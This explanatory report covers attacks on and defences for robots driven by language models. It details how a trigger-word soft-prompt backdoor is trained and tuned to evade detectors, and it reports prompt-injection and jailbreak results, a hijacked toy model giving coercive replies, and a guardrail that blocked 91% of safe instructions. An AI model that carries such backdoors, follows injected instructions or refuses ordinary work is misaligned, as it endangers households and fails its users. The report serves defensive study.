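Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, explain how they planted this backdoor. They targeted an arrangement in which a company runs a large language model on a server, and each type of robot adds a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the model to work such as cooking. If $F$ is the server's model, $S$ the soft prompt and $u$ the user's request, the plan is

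$$p = F(S \oplus u)$$

where $\oplus$ means joined end to end. In simplified form, the attacker trains $S$ to reduce two errors at once:

$$\min_S \; L\big(F(S \oplus u),\, p_{\text{normal}}\big) + L\big(F(S \oplus u \oplus \tau),\, p_{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trigger word and $L$ measures how far a plan is from the intended one. The first term keeps ordinary requests working, so a family trying out the robot would probably notice nothing wrong. The second term links the harmful plan to the trigger.

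The attacker has to supply the training examples or get into the tuning process. A contractor who adapts planners for a robot maker could do this. The attack doesn't change the server's model or the robot's hardware.

The researchers tested seven openly available models with two trigger words each, and the attack success rates ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The rate measures the share of harmful steps that appeared in the plan, so a plan to find and grab the knife without cutting anything would score two-thirds. Even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps. These rates apply only to written plans, because the researchers used the physical robot as a demonstration and gave no success rate for it.

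The backdoor was less well hidden on some models than the paper suggests. On the worst of the seven models, the harmful step also appeared in about 0.6% of plans for requests without the trigger. A family making 20 such requests a day would get a harmful plan about once every eight days, and would either discover the tampering or be injured. The rate was 0.2% or lower on the other six models.

Testing only ordinary chores would give a buyer little evidence of tampering. All five models that the researchers tested in a simulated home had a slightly higher average success rate across six chores after the tampering. Llama-2-7B, for example, rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Results for individual chores changed much more, in both directions, so the small rise in the average is probably due to chance.

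Al Nahian and colleagues used several triggers because many detectors look for one word with an unusually strong link to one output. When they picked ten trigger words by hand, unrelated words in the same position also set off the harmful plan 71.6% of the time, which would soon expose the backdoor. When software chose the triggers, this fell to 2.5%, and the weakest of the ten still worked 97.5% of the time. In another test, two triggers led to two different harmful plans, each with a success rate of 99.1%.

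In *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, DeGeurin (2026) quotes Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, saying "you can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots". The warning is fair, but the article's title makes the attack sound easier than it is, because the method works only on a planner that has been tampered with. The experiment also included no model larger than eight billion parameters and none of the proprietary models that lead current benchmarks.

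The researchers typed their triggers, some of which were made-up words that a speech recogniser might well replace with real ones. Ordinary phrases would avoid this problem. NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* describes a backdoor in a model that summarises radiology reports. Everyday wording triggered the backdoor, and the model then wrongly reported that no treatment was needed in 78% to 81% of cases. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) uses the robot's internal state as the trigger, so nobody would have to say anything.

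An attacker can also plant a backdoor without tampering with the planner's training. Huang and colleagues describe one attack that hides poisoned examples among those a model receives with its instructions. In another attack, TrojanRobot, the attacker inserts a maliciously trained image model between the planner and the perception module. A robot maker that buys or downloads such components would have to trust each supplier.

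### A second model that reads the plan

The same group's defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate language model to judge each plan before the robot carries it out. Plans are difficult to judge when their harmful steps are far apart. For example, pouring detergent into a glass may be harmless on its own, but using that glass to fill the coffee maker ten steps later could poison someone.

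In the simple version, the judge reads the whole plan and a description of the home at once. The full version, PROTEA, first removes objects from the description that don't appear in the plan. It then judges one action at a time and updates a record of what each action has changed, such as what is now in the glass.

For the test, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour from a set of 91 examples, including fire hazards, poisoning and the loss of important items. The table gives results for three of the six judges. Recall is the share of harmful plans that a judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

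| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

PROTEA, the more elaborate method, made these judges worse. When they looked at one step at a time, they raised alarms if the robot approached a rubbish bin or turned on a light. PROTEA helped the other three judges, which had missed between 21% and 49% of harmful plans when they read the whole plan. All the judges had the most trouble with plans that would lose someone's belongings, probably because throwing something away is usually a normal chore.

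False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home, where almost every plan is harmless. If a share $\pi$ of plans is harmful, recall is $r$ and the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless plans, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the judge catches 94% of those, and it wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only about one alarm in 530 would be real. A robot that makes 20 plans a day would raise a false alarm about once a day, and the residents would soon learn to dismiss its alarms.

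The experiment doesn't measure how well PROTEA stops the backdoor, because the plans didn't come from a tampered planner. An explicit instruction to cut a hand would probably be among the easiest to catch. PROTEA also needs a trustworthy judge and an accurate description of the room. In the MuTRAP set-up, the server's model could act as the judge, because it is clean when run without the tampered soft prompt. That wouldn't work if an attacker had tampered with the server's model itself.

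### Taking over a robot without using its model

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid robot. According to *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, anyone nearby can use the first method over Bluetooth without pairing or a password. The second, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), requires access to the same network as the robot and partly uses a file-upload function in its chat software. Both methods affect the robot's built-in software, or firmware, up to version 1.5.2.

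The Bluetooth attack gives an intruder control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Part of the problem was in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking whether that user owned the robot.

Unitree added that check in July, before the disclosure. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) still reported no confirmed firmware fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released one on 1 September, though Laflamme hasn't tested it. Robots with the update are probably safe from this attack, but a G1 in storage at a university may not have had an update for months.

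Laflamme says that one hijacked G1 could infect the next one within Bluetooth range, and tested this on two robots in one room. A year earlier, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre made the same claim about a different Bluetooth flaw in two Unitree humanoid models and two robot dog models, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Such an infection could spread through a warehouse or laboratory full of robots, but is much less likely to spread between homes while few people own a robot.

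Unitree's Go2 robot dog has had similar security problems. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws, one of which let the researchers hide a program in the robot that ran when someone pressed certain buttons on the normal remote control. Like a backdoor in a model, the program had a trigger and hidden behaviour, but it involved no machine learning. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another Go2 flaw from October, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, which attackers are not known to have used.

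INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that an outsider could obtain the key that protects Unitree's firmware updates and alter an update so that the robot would still trust it. The weakness appeared to affect every robot Unitree sold in February 2026, although nobody had publicly shown how to deliver an altered update. If a robot stores its own language model, such an update could replace it with one that contains a backdoor.

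Attackers can also use language to break into the rest of a robot's system. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described how they did this in a 2025 talk listed by CCC, the German hackers' association. They used prompt injection against the AI agent in Unitree's robots to gain full control of the software. They also used a cloud flaw to take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. A robot's chat function may therefore need the same protection as its network ports.

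### Companion robots and vacuum cleaners

A flaw in a server that many robots share matters more than a flaw in one robot. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarised an investigation by The Verge into Eiliko, a talking toy robot. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, and the data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. Anyone could open the web addresses that held photographs of children and short sound recordings.

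A reporter bought an Eiliko toy and talked to it for ten minutes, and within minutes Azdoufal had the full transcript. Azdoufal then changed the toy's memory and how its language model responded. The toy called the reporter by the wrong name and said the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some of the model's safety training still worked, and the toy warned the reporter against getting into a stranger's car.

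Azdoufal says an attacker could change the whole fleet this way at once. The Verge's demonstration changed only one robot, although conversations from all the robots were accessible. The table compares this case with the G1 and two vacuum cleaners.

| Robot | What the researcher could reach | How far the demonstration went | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU | Movement, cameras and speakers | Two robots in one room | Cloud fix in July 2026; firmware in September, which the researcher hasn't tested |
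| Eiliko | Conversations, profiles, memory and replies | Data from the whole fleet; altered replies on one robot | Energize Lab won't answer questions about the exposed data |
| DJI vacuum | Live cameras, microphones and floor plans | Thousands of robots reporting in live | Two patches in February 2026; the researcher says other flaws remained |
| Shark vacuum | Remote control and, on some models, the camera, home map and Wi-Fi password | Two vacuums that the researcher had bought | Cloud fix in July 2026 |

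Azdoufal also found the DJI flaw. According to Fortune (2026), DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that DJI told The Verge it had fixed the problem, and about half an hour later Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting in. DJI also pointed out that the connection was encrypted. Encryption stops eavesdropping on the way to the server, but it doesn't stop the server from giving the data to the wrong person.

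The Shark researcher saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers on one part of the network in 24 hours. Devices with about 674,000 of those numbers sent a reply linked to the command feature. This suggests how many vacuums an attacker might have reached, but there is no public evidence that anyone hijacked them.

### A database of robot flaws

These cases drew attention because they were striking, so they may not be typical. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis, which Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises, assessed 1,134 entries. An attacker could exploit 897 of them (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware.

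Of these entries, 255 concerned robots. About two-thirds allowed an attack over a network without a login or a mistake by the user. The group found evidence of a fix for 127, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, though this doesn't mean that anyone has caused such harm.

The database counts a flaw in a rare industrial arm the same as one in a popular vacuum. Researchers tend to study robots they can afford and attacks they can try from a desk, which probably raises the share of network flaws. Where no fix is listed, the manufacturer may have fixed the flaw without announcing it. The security company VicOne helped build the database, and CTFtime lists VicOne's researchers as organisers of the group's hacking events, so the people counting the flaws have a commercial interest in the subject. Alias Robotics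 had started a similar collection years earlier, which its paper *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* presents as a community project.

The figures are not a reliable basis for comparing conventional flaws with prompt injection. A database entry usually names a product and the versions that a patch would fix. A model's general tendency to follow instructions on a wall sign isn't tied to particular versions, so the figures probably leave out much of the danger from written and spoken instructions.

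### People who steer from a distance

Home humanoids can't yet do many chores on their own, so a company may offer a remote operator who sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body. When 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it let owners book an employee to guide the robot through a chore it hadn't learned. The company said operators would connect only with the owner's approval, and owners could blur people in the picture and mark parts of the home off limits.

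These are sensible terms, but the owner's approval doesn't cover everyone in the house. A visiting nurse or a grandson may not know that a stranger is watching. Blurring people also leaves letters, medicine boxes and the bedroom layout in view, and it doesn't block sound, so an operator who connects to fold laundry may overhear a phone call about a diagnosis.

It also matters whether the terms are a rule for staff or a limit built into the robot. If the company's server decides who may connect, a flaw in that server can let anyone in, as happened with DJI's vacuums. *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*, from Which?, describes a small home robot that a stranger could drive around, and watch and speak through, without the family knowing. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

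Even a legitimate operator can lose control of a robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog for military and security use. One let an intruder join a live session without the operator noticing, and another let an intruder lock the operator out and keep them from regaining control. The manufacturer had not announced a fix. If this happened to a home humanoid, the company might be unable to help an owner who called its helpline, and someone would have to press the button on the robot.

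A robot can send data out of the home even when no remote operator is controlling it. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* cites researchers who found that a G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without its operator's knowledge. The data may have included sound, video and maps of the room. Even families that never use a remote operator have reason to ask what the robot sends, where the data goes and how long the company keeps it.

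Remote operators may also make a robot safer. A person who looks at the bottle before the robot pours is much more likely than today's models to notice that it contains descaler, and can ask the resident what she meant. But this protection disappears when the internet connection fails, and a company with thousands of robots can't have a person watch each one all day.

### What a language model adds to a break-in

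None of the vacuum flaws depended on a language model, and an intruder doesn't need one to watch a family or drive a machine into furniture. An infection can reportedly spread between Unitree's robots through their Bluetooth software, also without a language model.

A robot vacuum's map can show an intruder where the bedroom is, but conversations with a language model may reveal who sleeps there, when that person is alone and what they fear. Energize Lab's service had turned conversations into profiles, one of which described a 52-year-old woman as isolated and slow to trust her family. That profile would be far more useful to a fraudster than a floor plan. Azdoufal could search for the word "suicide" to find users who had asked about death.

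An intruder can also alter the robot's memory. The planner may use stored facts about the household whenever it makes a plan, so a false entry can do harm long after the break-in. If someone changed a record to show that a grandmother hadn't had her evening tablets, the robot might bring her a second dose even though its software was working correctly. Installing a patch wouldn't necessarily remove the false entry, so the company would also need a clean copy of the memory from before the intrusion.

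When a planner receives false data, investigators may find a log that looks reasonable, as with the false range readings in RIPA. For example, if the planner receives a false medication record, its logged reason for giving the tablets could be that they were due.

The model can also make an attack easier. An intruder who takes over the motors of a humanoid with 29 joints still has to make it walk and grasp, which takes considerable skill. If the intruder instead gives the planner a one-sentence false instruction, the robot's own software controls those movements.

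Finally, many robots may share one model. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 robots, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being taken over in a year. If attackers have to break into each robot separately, they will take over about ten a year. If all the robots use one server, there may be a one-in-1,000 chance that attackers take over all 10,000 at once. The average number of takeovers per year is the same, but no company could send technicians to 10,000 homes in an afternoon. A shared server also makes repairs faster. Shark's owners, for example, didn't have to install anything.

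### Which danger is nearer

Recorded Future mainly emphasizes conventional weaknesses, such as keys built into the software, open wireless interfaces and insecure cloud services. It considers a major physical incident involving a hacked robot almost certain within ten years. The company, which sells security intelligence, gives no calculation for this forecast in its report. It also mentions a real case in which a remote hacker used Ecovacs vacuum cleaners to shout obscenities and racial slurs. The evidence on notes, voices and backdoors comes from experiments and demonstrations.

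The argument is convincing when the attacker is remote. Conventional flaws affect products that people already own, and one stolen certificate or missing ownership check can give an attacker access to robots in thousands of homes. AI is also making such flaws easier to find. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs in a test without hints. Manufacturers can use the same tools, but owners benefit only if the fixes reach their robots.

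The argument is weaker for people in the same room as the robot. A guest, a child or an abusive partner may not know how to exploit a Bluetooth flaw but can easily talk to the robot or leave it a note. Manufacturers can also repair most conventional flaws once they know about them, but no known patch makes a language model reliably separate information from instructions. As companies close the easier network routes and more homes get robots with useful hands, attacks through language may become the larger share of the problem.

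Backdoors seem the least likely of these dangers to affect an ordinary household. Planting one requires access to the training process or the supply of components, and an attacker with access to a manufacturer's update system could usually do harm more directly. The main advantage of a backdoor is that it can stay hidden through testing, which would matter more to someone targeting a hospital or a whole fleet of robots than to a burglar.

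A family choosing a robot today would learn more from the maker's record on updates than from the robot's score on a jailbreak test. The family could ask how quickly the company fixed its last serious flaw, how many years it will keep releasing updates, and whether the robot still works safely without an internet connection.

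## Checks between the model and the motors

A bad instruction that the model accepts can't hurt anyone until the motors move, and designers can add checks at several points before then. In Gong and colleagues' notation, software can label the request $u$ and the observations $o_t$ before they reach the planner, compare the plan $p_t$ with safety rules and what the user authorised, and adjust the action $a_t$ before it becomes a motor command. The hardware can then limit the robot's speed and force. Each check uses different information, so each catches different mistakes.

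### Recording where each input came from

A language model processes orders and observations as one sequence, so other software has to record where each one came from. Security researchers call this record provenance. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives every value one of eight labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieval, memory or model. A destination that the robot reads off a wall sign gets the label "camera", even if the sign looks official.

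For each field of a task, such as the destination or the object to carry, the designer lists the sources that may change it. A source with label $\lambda$ may change field $f$ only if

$$\lambda \in \text{AllowedSrc}(f)$$

Checks between the model and the motors can limit what each source of information is allowed to change. For example, a trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor may change its destination. Setting permissions by source is more useful than trusting or distrusting a whole prompt, because one prompt can contain a nurse's request, the text of a sign and the model's own notes.

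*PROVISO* (2026) applies a similar rule to software agents. Outside content may supply values but may not change the objective. In a kitchen, a robot could read a label to find the water bottle, but the label couldn't change its task of fetching water. Anything the agent writes after reading outside content is also marked as outside content. Otherwise, an attacker could get an instruction trusted by having the model repeat it.

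Developers can enforce such rules in several ways. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), StruQ sends instructions and data through separate channels, CaMeL keeps the sequence of steps apart from the data those steps use, and Fides enforces labels while the agent runs. All three come from work on software agents. For robots, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* recommends also recording how fresh each piece of information is and which actions its source may influence.

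If the labels are right and the software enforces them, text from an untrusted source can't change a protected field. But a label records only where information came from, and the information may still be false. For example, a sticker with the word "water" on a bottle of descaler can give the robot a false description of the bottle, and the labels don't prevent this because the camera is supposed to provide descriptions of objects.

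The labels can also be wrong. The robot hears both residents and the television through its microphone, so it has to rely on speaker verification, which makes errors, to decide whose speech to label "operator". AuthGuard-R avoids this problem by treating ordinary speech as an observation by default, which is safe but awkward in homes where people bought the robot to talk to it.

### Whether anyone authorised the action

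AuthGuard-R's main idea is that an action can be physically safe but unauthorised. In Chepuri and Srivastava's example, an operator asks a hospital robot to carry a medicine package from the pharmacy to nurse station 101. The robot's camera then picks up a printed notice that station 101 is closed and all deliveries should go to station 103. A collision check would allow the robot to drive to station 103, since it could get there without touching anyone, but the operator authorised only station 101.

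Before the robot sets off, AuthGuard-R converts the request into a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, areas, limits and expiry time. The operator checks the mission and signs it digitally, so that any later change invalidates the signature. The planner can then propose anything, but a conventional program called the authorisation gate compares each proposed action with the signed mission. A separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both accept:

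$$\text{execute}(a) = G_{\text{authorised}}(a) \land G_{\text{safe}}(a)$$

The mission also limits which skills a request can enable. A delivery needs navigation but not video recording, so the gate would reject an attempt to start recording. In a home, a request for water could let the robot walk and grasp objects in the kitchen but not open the cupboard under the sink. Riskier actions can require approval from more people. One operator's approval might be enough for a public corridor, while a restricted room might also require a supervisor's.

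Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 actions that were unauthorised but physically harmless, so the safety gate alone inevitably allowed all 11. The two gates together stopped all 11 and allowed all seven legitimate actions in the test.

In 240 trials, two language models received misleading text through untrusted channels. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109. In 17 of its 23 unauthorised proposals, Claude had swapped the object, which is a worrying weakness in a robot that carries medicine.

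The perfect score is less surprising given that the gate only compares each action with a list and doesn't have to recognise an attack. Most of the risk therefore comes from errors in the list. In an early run, the gate let the robot return to its base because the mission omitted the condition that its battery be low. Once the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Seven legitimate actions are too few to measure how often the gate would block normal work, since no false rejections in seven is consistent with a true rate of up to about 35%. The researchers tested the gate on symbolic actions and haven't yet connected it to a robot or a full simulator.

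AuthGuard-R can't correct a mission that an operator has signed by mistake. It also can't detect that the robot is in room 103 if the robot's positioning system reports room 101. An intruder can bypass AuthGuard-R by sending commands directly to the motors.

Even when this check works, it delays the robot. If station 101 really has closed, the robot has to wait for someone to sign a new mission. A nurse may be able to do that quickly, but a woman with dementia can't be expected to review a list of permissions before she gets a glass of water. A family could approve everyday tasks in advance, but approving a broader set of tasks would weaken the protection.

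### Checking a plan against rules

An authorised plan can still be dangerous, because the person giving the order may want to cause harm or may not have noticed a hazard. Plan checkers look for such dangers. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, one of the best known. Its designer provides general rules, such as not harming people. A second language model receives these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings, but not the user's request, so a jailbreak cannot reach it directly.

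The second model rewrites the rules as exact conditions for that particular place. It uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. For example,

$$\varphi_1 = G\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 3})$$

means that the robot must never go to region 3. The $G$ stands for "globally", or at every step, and $\neg$ means "not". A conventional program joins the conditions into $\varphi_{\text{safe}} = \varphi_1 \land \varphi_2 \land \dots \land \varphi_n$ and goes through the plan step by step to see whether it satisfies them. If it doesn't, the program replaces it with a plan that does.

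Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever the planner proposed, but they can't prove that $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ describes safety correctly, because a language model wrote it. In their simulations, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the strongest non-adaptive attack from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. The robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks, all of which had worked without it.

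RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. It has no condition to protect a person who isn't in the map yet, although it adds one as soon as the robot detects them. A false entry would be harder to recover from than a missing one.

RoboGuard performed much worse in an independent comparison. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, which used GPT-4o as its planner. The researchers gave the robot 300 harmful instructions, disguised by five jailbreak methods, and 300 safe ones. RoboGuard cut the share of attacks that ended in harm from 47.7% to 23.9%, but made safe tasks take 2.8 times as long. RoboGuard probably did worse partly because these tests included hazards such as fire and poisoning, whereas its original tests mostly concerned where the robot went.

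Wang and colleagues report that RoboGuard never intervened in 82% of the attacks, and they credit its ability to replan for the 24-percentage-point drop in harm. But intervening in 18% of attacks can't by itself reduce harm that much. Perhaps their count misses some cases in which RoboGuard changed the plan.

The table shows other guardrails from the same comparison.

| Guardrail | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed | Time compared with no guardrail |
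|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | 1.0 |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | about 1 |
| EMBGuard, reading the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | about 1 |
| RoboSafe, generated rules for each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe has the best result on harm, but it intervened on 92.8% of the attacks and 91.0% of the safe instructions. Most of its protection therefore came from stopping the robot whether or not the instruction was safe.

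A simpler filter, which used Llama Guard to read only the text of the request, did surprisingly well. With it, 20.1% of attacks ended in harm, and it blocked just 2.7% of safe instructions. However, all five attack methods changed the request itself, and this filter would miss an attack that came from a note on the wall. RIPA's filter does read text from the surroundings, but it had trouble detecting disguised messages.

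Giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard the robot's camera image made them worse at stopping attacks. When checking the robot's plan, Llama Guard let through 66.1% of attacks with the image and 44.4% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary-looking kitchen makes a request seem harmless. This is discouraging because sometimes only the image can show that a bottle contains descaler.

*RoboJailBench* (2026) reports better results for RoboGuard. On one set of instructions, the robot still accepted every harmless goal with RoboGuard in place, although accepting a goal is easier than completing the task. RoboGuard's combined score implies that the robot rejected about 65% of attacks.

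### Orders that mix safe and unsafe parts

People often ask a robot for several things at once. If only some of them are hazardous, a checker that can only accept or reject the whole request will either allow the hazard or refuse useful work. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes RuleGraph, which is designed to remove the harmful part of a request and do the rest. In one example, the robot should put an oven mitt on the counter but refuse to leave the oven on with its door open.

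RuleGraph turns six general principles into rules for the particular building. It splits the request into parts, judges each part in the context of the whole, and writes a goal that includes only the legitimate parts. For every relevant rule, it makes, checks and corrects a separate plan, then merges these plans in stages until a single plan satisfies all the rules. The model that judges the plans never receives the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the result.

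The researchers wrote 97 long instructions, most of which combined ordinary chores with one hidden attack. In this table, a result is correct if the robot did every legitimate task and nothing harmful, or refused a request that was entirely harmful.

| Method | Attack succeeded | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 5.2% | 19.6% |
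| RuleGraph | 0.0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 purely safe instructions in a separate test, and it stopped every attack by an opponent who could see its intermediate decisions. These are very good results, though no successes in 97 attacks is still consistent with a true success rate of about 3%. Taheri and colleagues wrote the test to expose the weakness that RuleGraph addresses, and RuleGraph received a symbolic description of the room instead of recognising objects with a camera. RuleGraph must also be slow, because it calls language models many more times than RoboGuard, whose checks took 7.6 seconds per safe task in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

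RoboGuard's failures in this test involved wrong conditions, which its proof does not rule out. For the oven, the second model wrote a condition that forbade the robot from turning the oven off instead of on, and the conventional program enforced that condition as written. In another case, RoboGuard's condition required the robot to put a carbon monoxide detector on a closet shelf, which was the attacker's goal. The model that writes the conditions isn't supposed to receive the request, so the version in this test may differ from the original design.

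### A monitor with proofs

Plan checkers mostly run before the robot moves. Other monitors check measurements throughout the movement, and some of these come with mathematical proofs. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote such a monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs. The proofs apply to the program that runs, so nobody has to show separately that the code matches the design.

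LeanSafeHRC receives the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, and signals that show whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency. It compares the distance, speed and force with their thresholds, then chooses one of four responses.

| Assessed risk | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody nearby, or all readings within limits | Continue |
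| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Slow down |
| Danger | Person within the stopping distance, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proves three main theorems for every possible set of thresholds and readings. The monitor always picks a response that its policy permits for the assessed risk. It lets the robot continue normally only when the assessed risk is "safe". And it always picks the mildest response that the policy permits.

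All three theorems concern the assessed risk. If the camera misses a person, the monitor can apply its rules correctly and still let the robot continue. The theorems hold for any set of thresholds, even one with a stopping distance of one millimetre. They don't show that the brakes will work or that the robot will stop in time. Rashid tested the monitor on seven invented situations without connecting it to a robot or live sensors.

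The proofs rule out mistakes in the program's decision logic, such as letting the robot continue when an unusual combination of readings means it should stop. Ordinary testing can easily miss such a combination. But the policy itself assumes that stopping is always more cautious than slowing down, which may be false if the robot is holding someone up.

### Safe sets and barrier conditions

A monitor that waits for a reading to cross a threshold may act too late. A control barrier function slows the robot as it approaches the limit. Engineers first choose a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$, which includes positions and speeds. The safe set contains all the states where this function isn't negative:

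$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

For a robot near a person, a simple choice is $h = d - d_{\min}$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. The barrier condition then limits how quickly $h$ may fall:

$$\dot{h}(x, a) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the robot takes action $a$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The robot may approach quickly when $h$ is large but may not come any closer when $h$ reaches zero. If the robot starts in the safe set and always meets the condition, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so $h$ never becomes negative.

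Suppose the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed $v$, so that $\dot{h} = -v$. The condition becomes $v \le \alpha(d - d_{\min})$. With $d_{\min}$ at 0.5 metres and $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the robot may travel at 1 metre per second when it is 1.5 metres away, but only 0.2 metres per second at 0.7 metres.

A safety filter uses this condition to correct the model's movements. If the model proposes $a_{\text{model}}$, the filter picks the closest action that is allowed:

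$$\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{model}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,a) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

The filter works the same way whether the proposal came from a model's mistake or an attacker. It also works with a vision-language-action model that has no written plan to check. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added a filter to such a model to protect the whole arm and anything it was holding. In simulation, the rate of collision avoidance rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more of its tasks. They also ran the filter on a real arm while people reached into its workspace.

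Despite the proof that $h$ never becomes negative, VLPSA did not avoid all collisions. The proof assumes that the robot has the correct location of everything around it, that engineers have modelled its movements accurately, and that an allowed action exists at every moment. The first assumption fails if, for example, a camera misses the edge of a table.

An ordinary barrier function also treats a person and a cardboard box of the same shape alike. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) used a vision-language model to adjust how cautious the filter was. The robot left 0.405 metres more room for a person than for a harmless object of the same shape. The model took an average of 0.158 seconds to respond, so it ran alongside the filter, which kept updating about every 0.017 seconds without waiting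 for it.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

Real robots can't change speed instantly, and people don't stand still. Engineers therefore calculate a protective distance, which has to be large enough for the robot to stop before anyone reaches it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Without its allowances for measurement error and intrusion, it is

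$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the system's reaction time, $t_s$ the time the robot takes to brake, and $b$ the distance it covers while braking.

For example, a robot might move at 1 metre per second, take 0.3 seconds to react and have brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It travels $1 \times 0.3 = 0.30$ metres before it starts to brake and $1^2 / (2 \times 2) = 0.25$ metres while braking, a total of 0.55 metres. Braking takes half a second, so the whole stop takes 0.8 seconds. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers $1.6 \times 0.8 = 1.28$ metres in that time. The robot therefore has to start reacting when they are at least 1.83 metres apart.

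The same calculation with other speeds and reaction times gives these distances.

| Robot speed | Reaction time | Robot travels | Person covers | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.55 m | 1.28 m | 1.83 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.21 m | 0.88 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.03 m | 0.56 m | 0.59 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.25 m | 2.40 m | 3.65 m |

A slower robot needs less clearance, but even one that is barely moving needs more than half a metre, because the person keeps walking while it reacts. A language model that takes a second to answer shouldn't decide when to brake, because the robot would then need 3.65 metres of clear floor (last row), which few bedrooms have.

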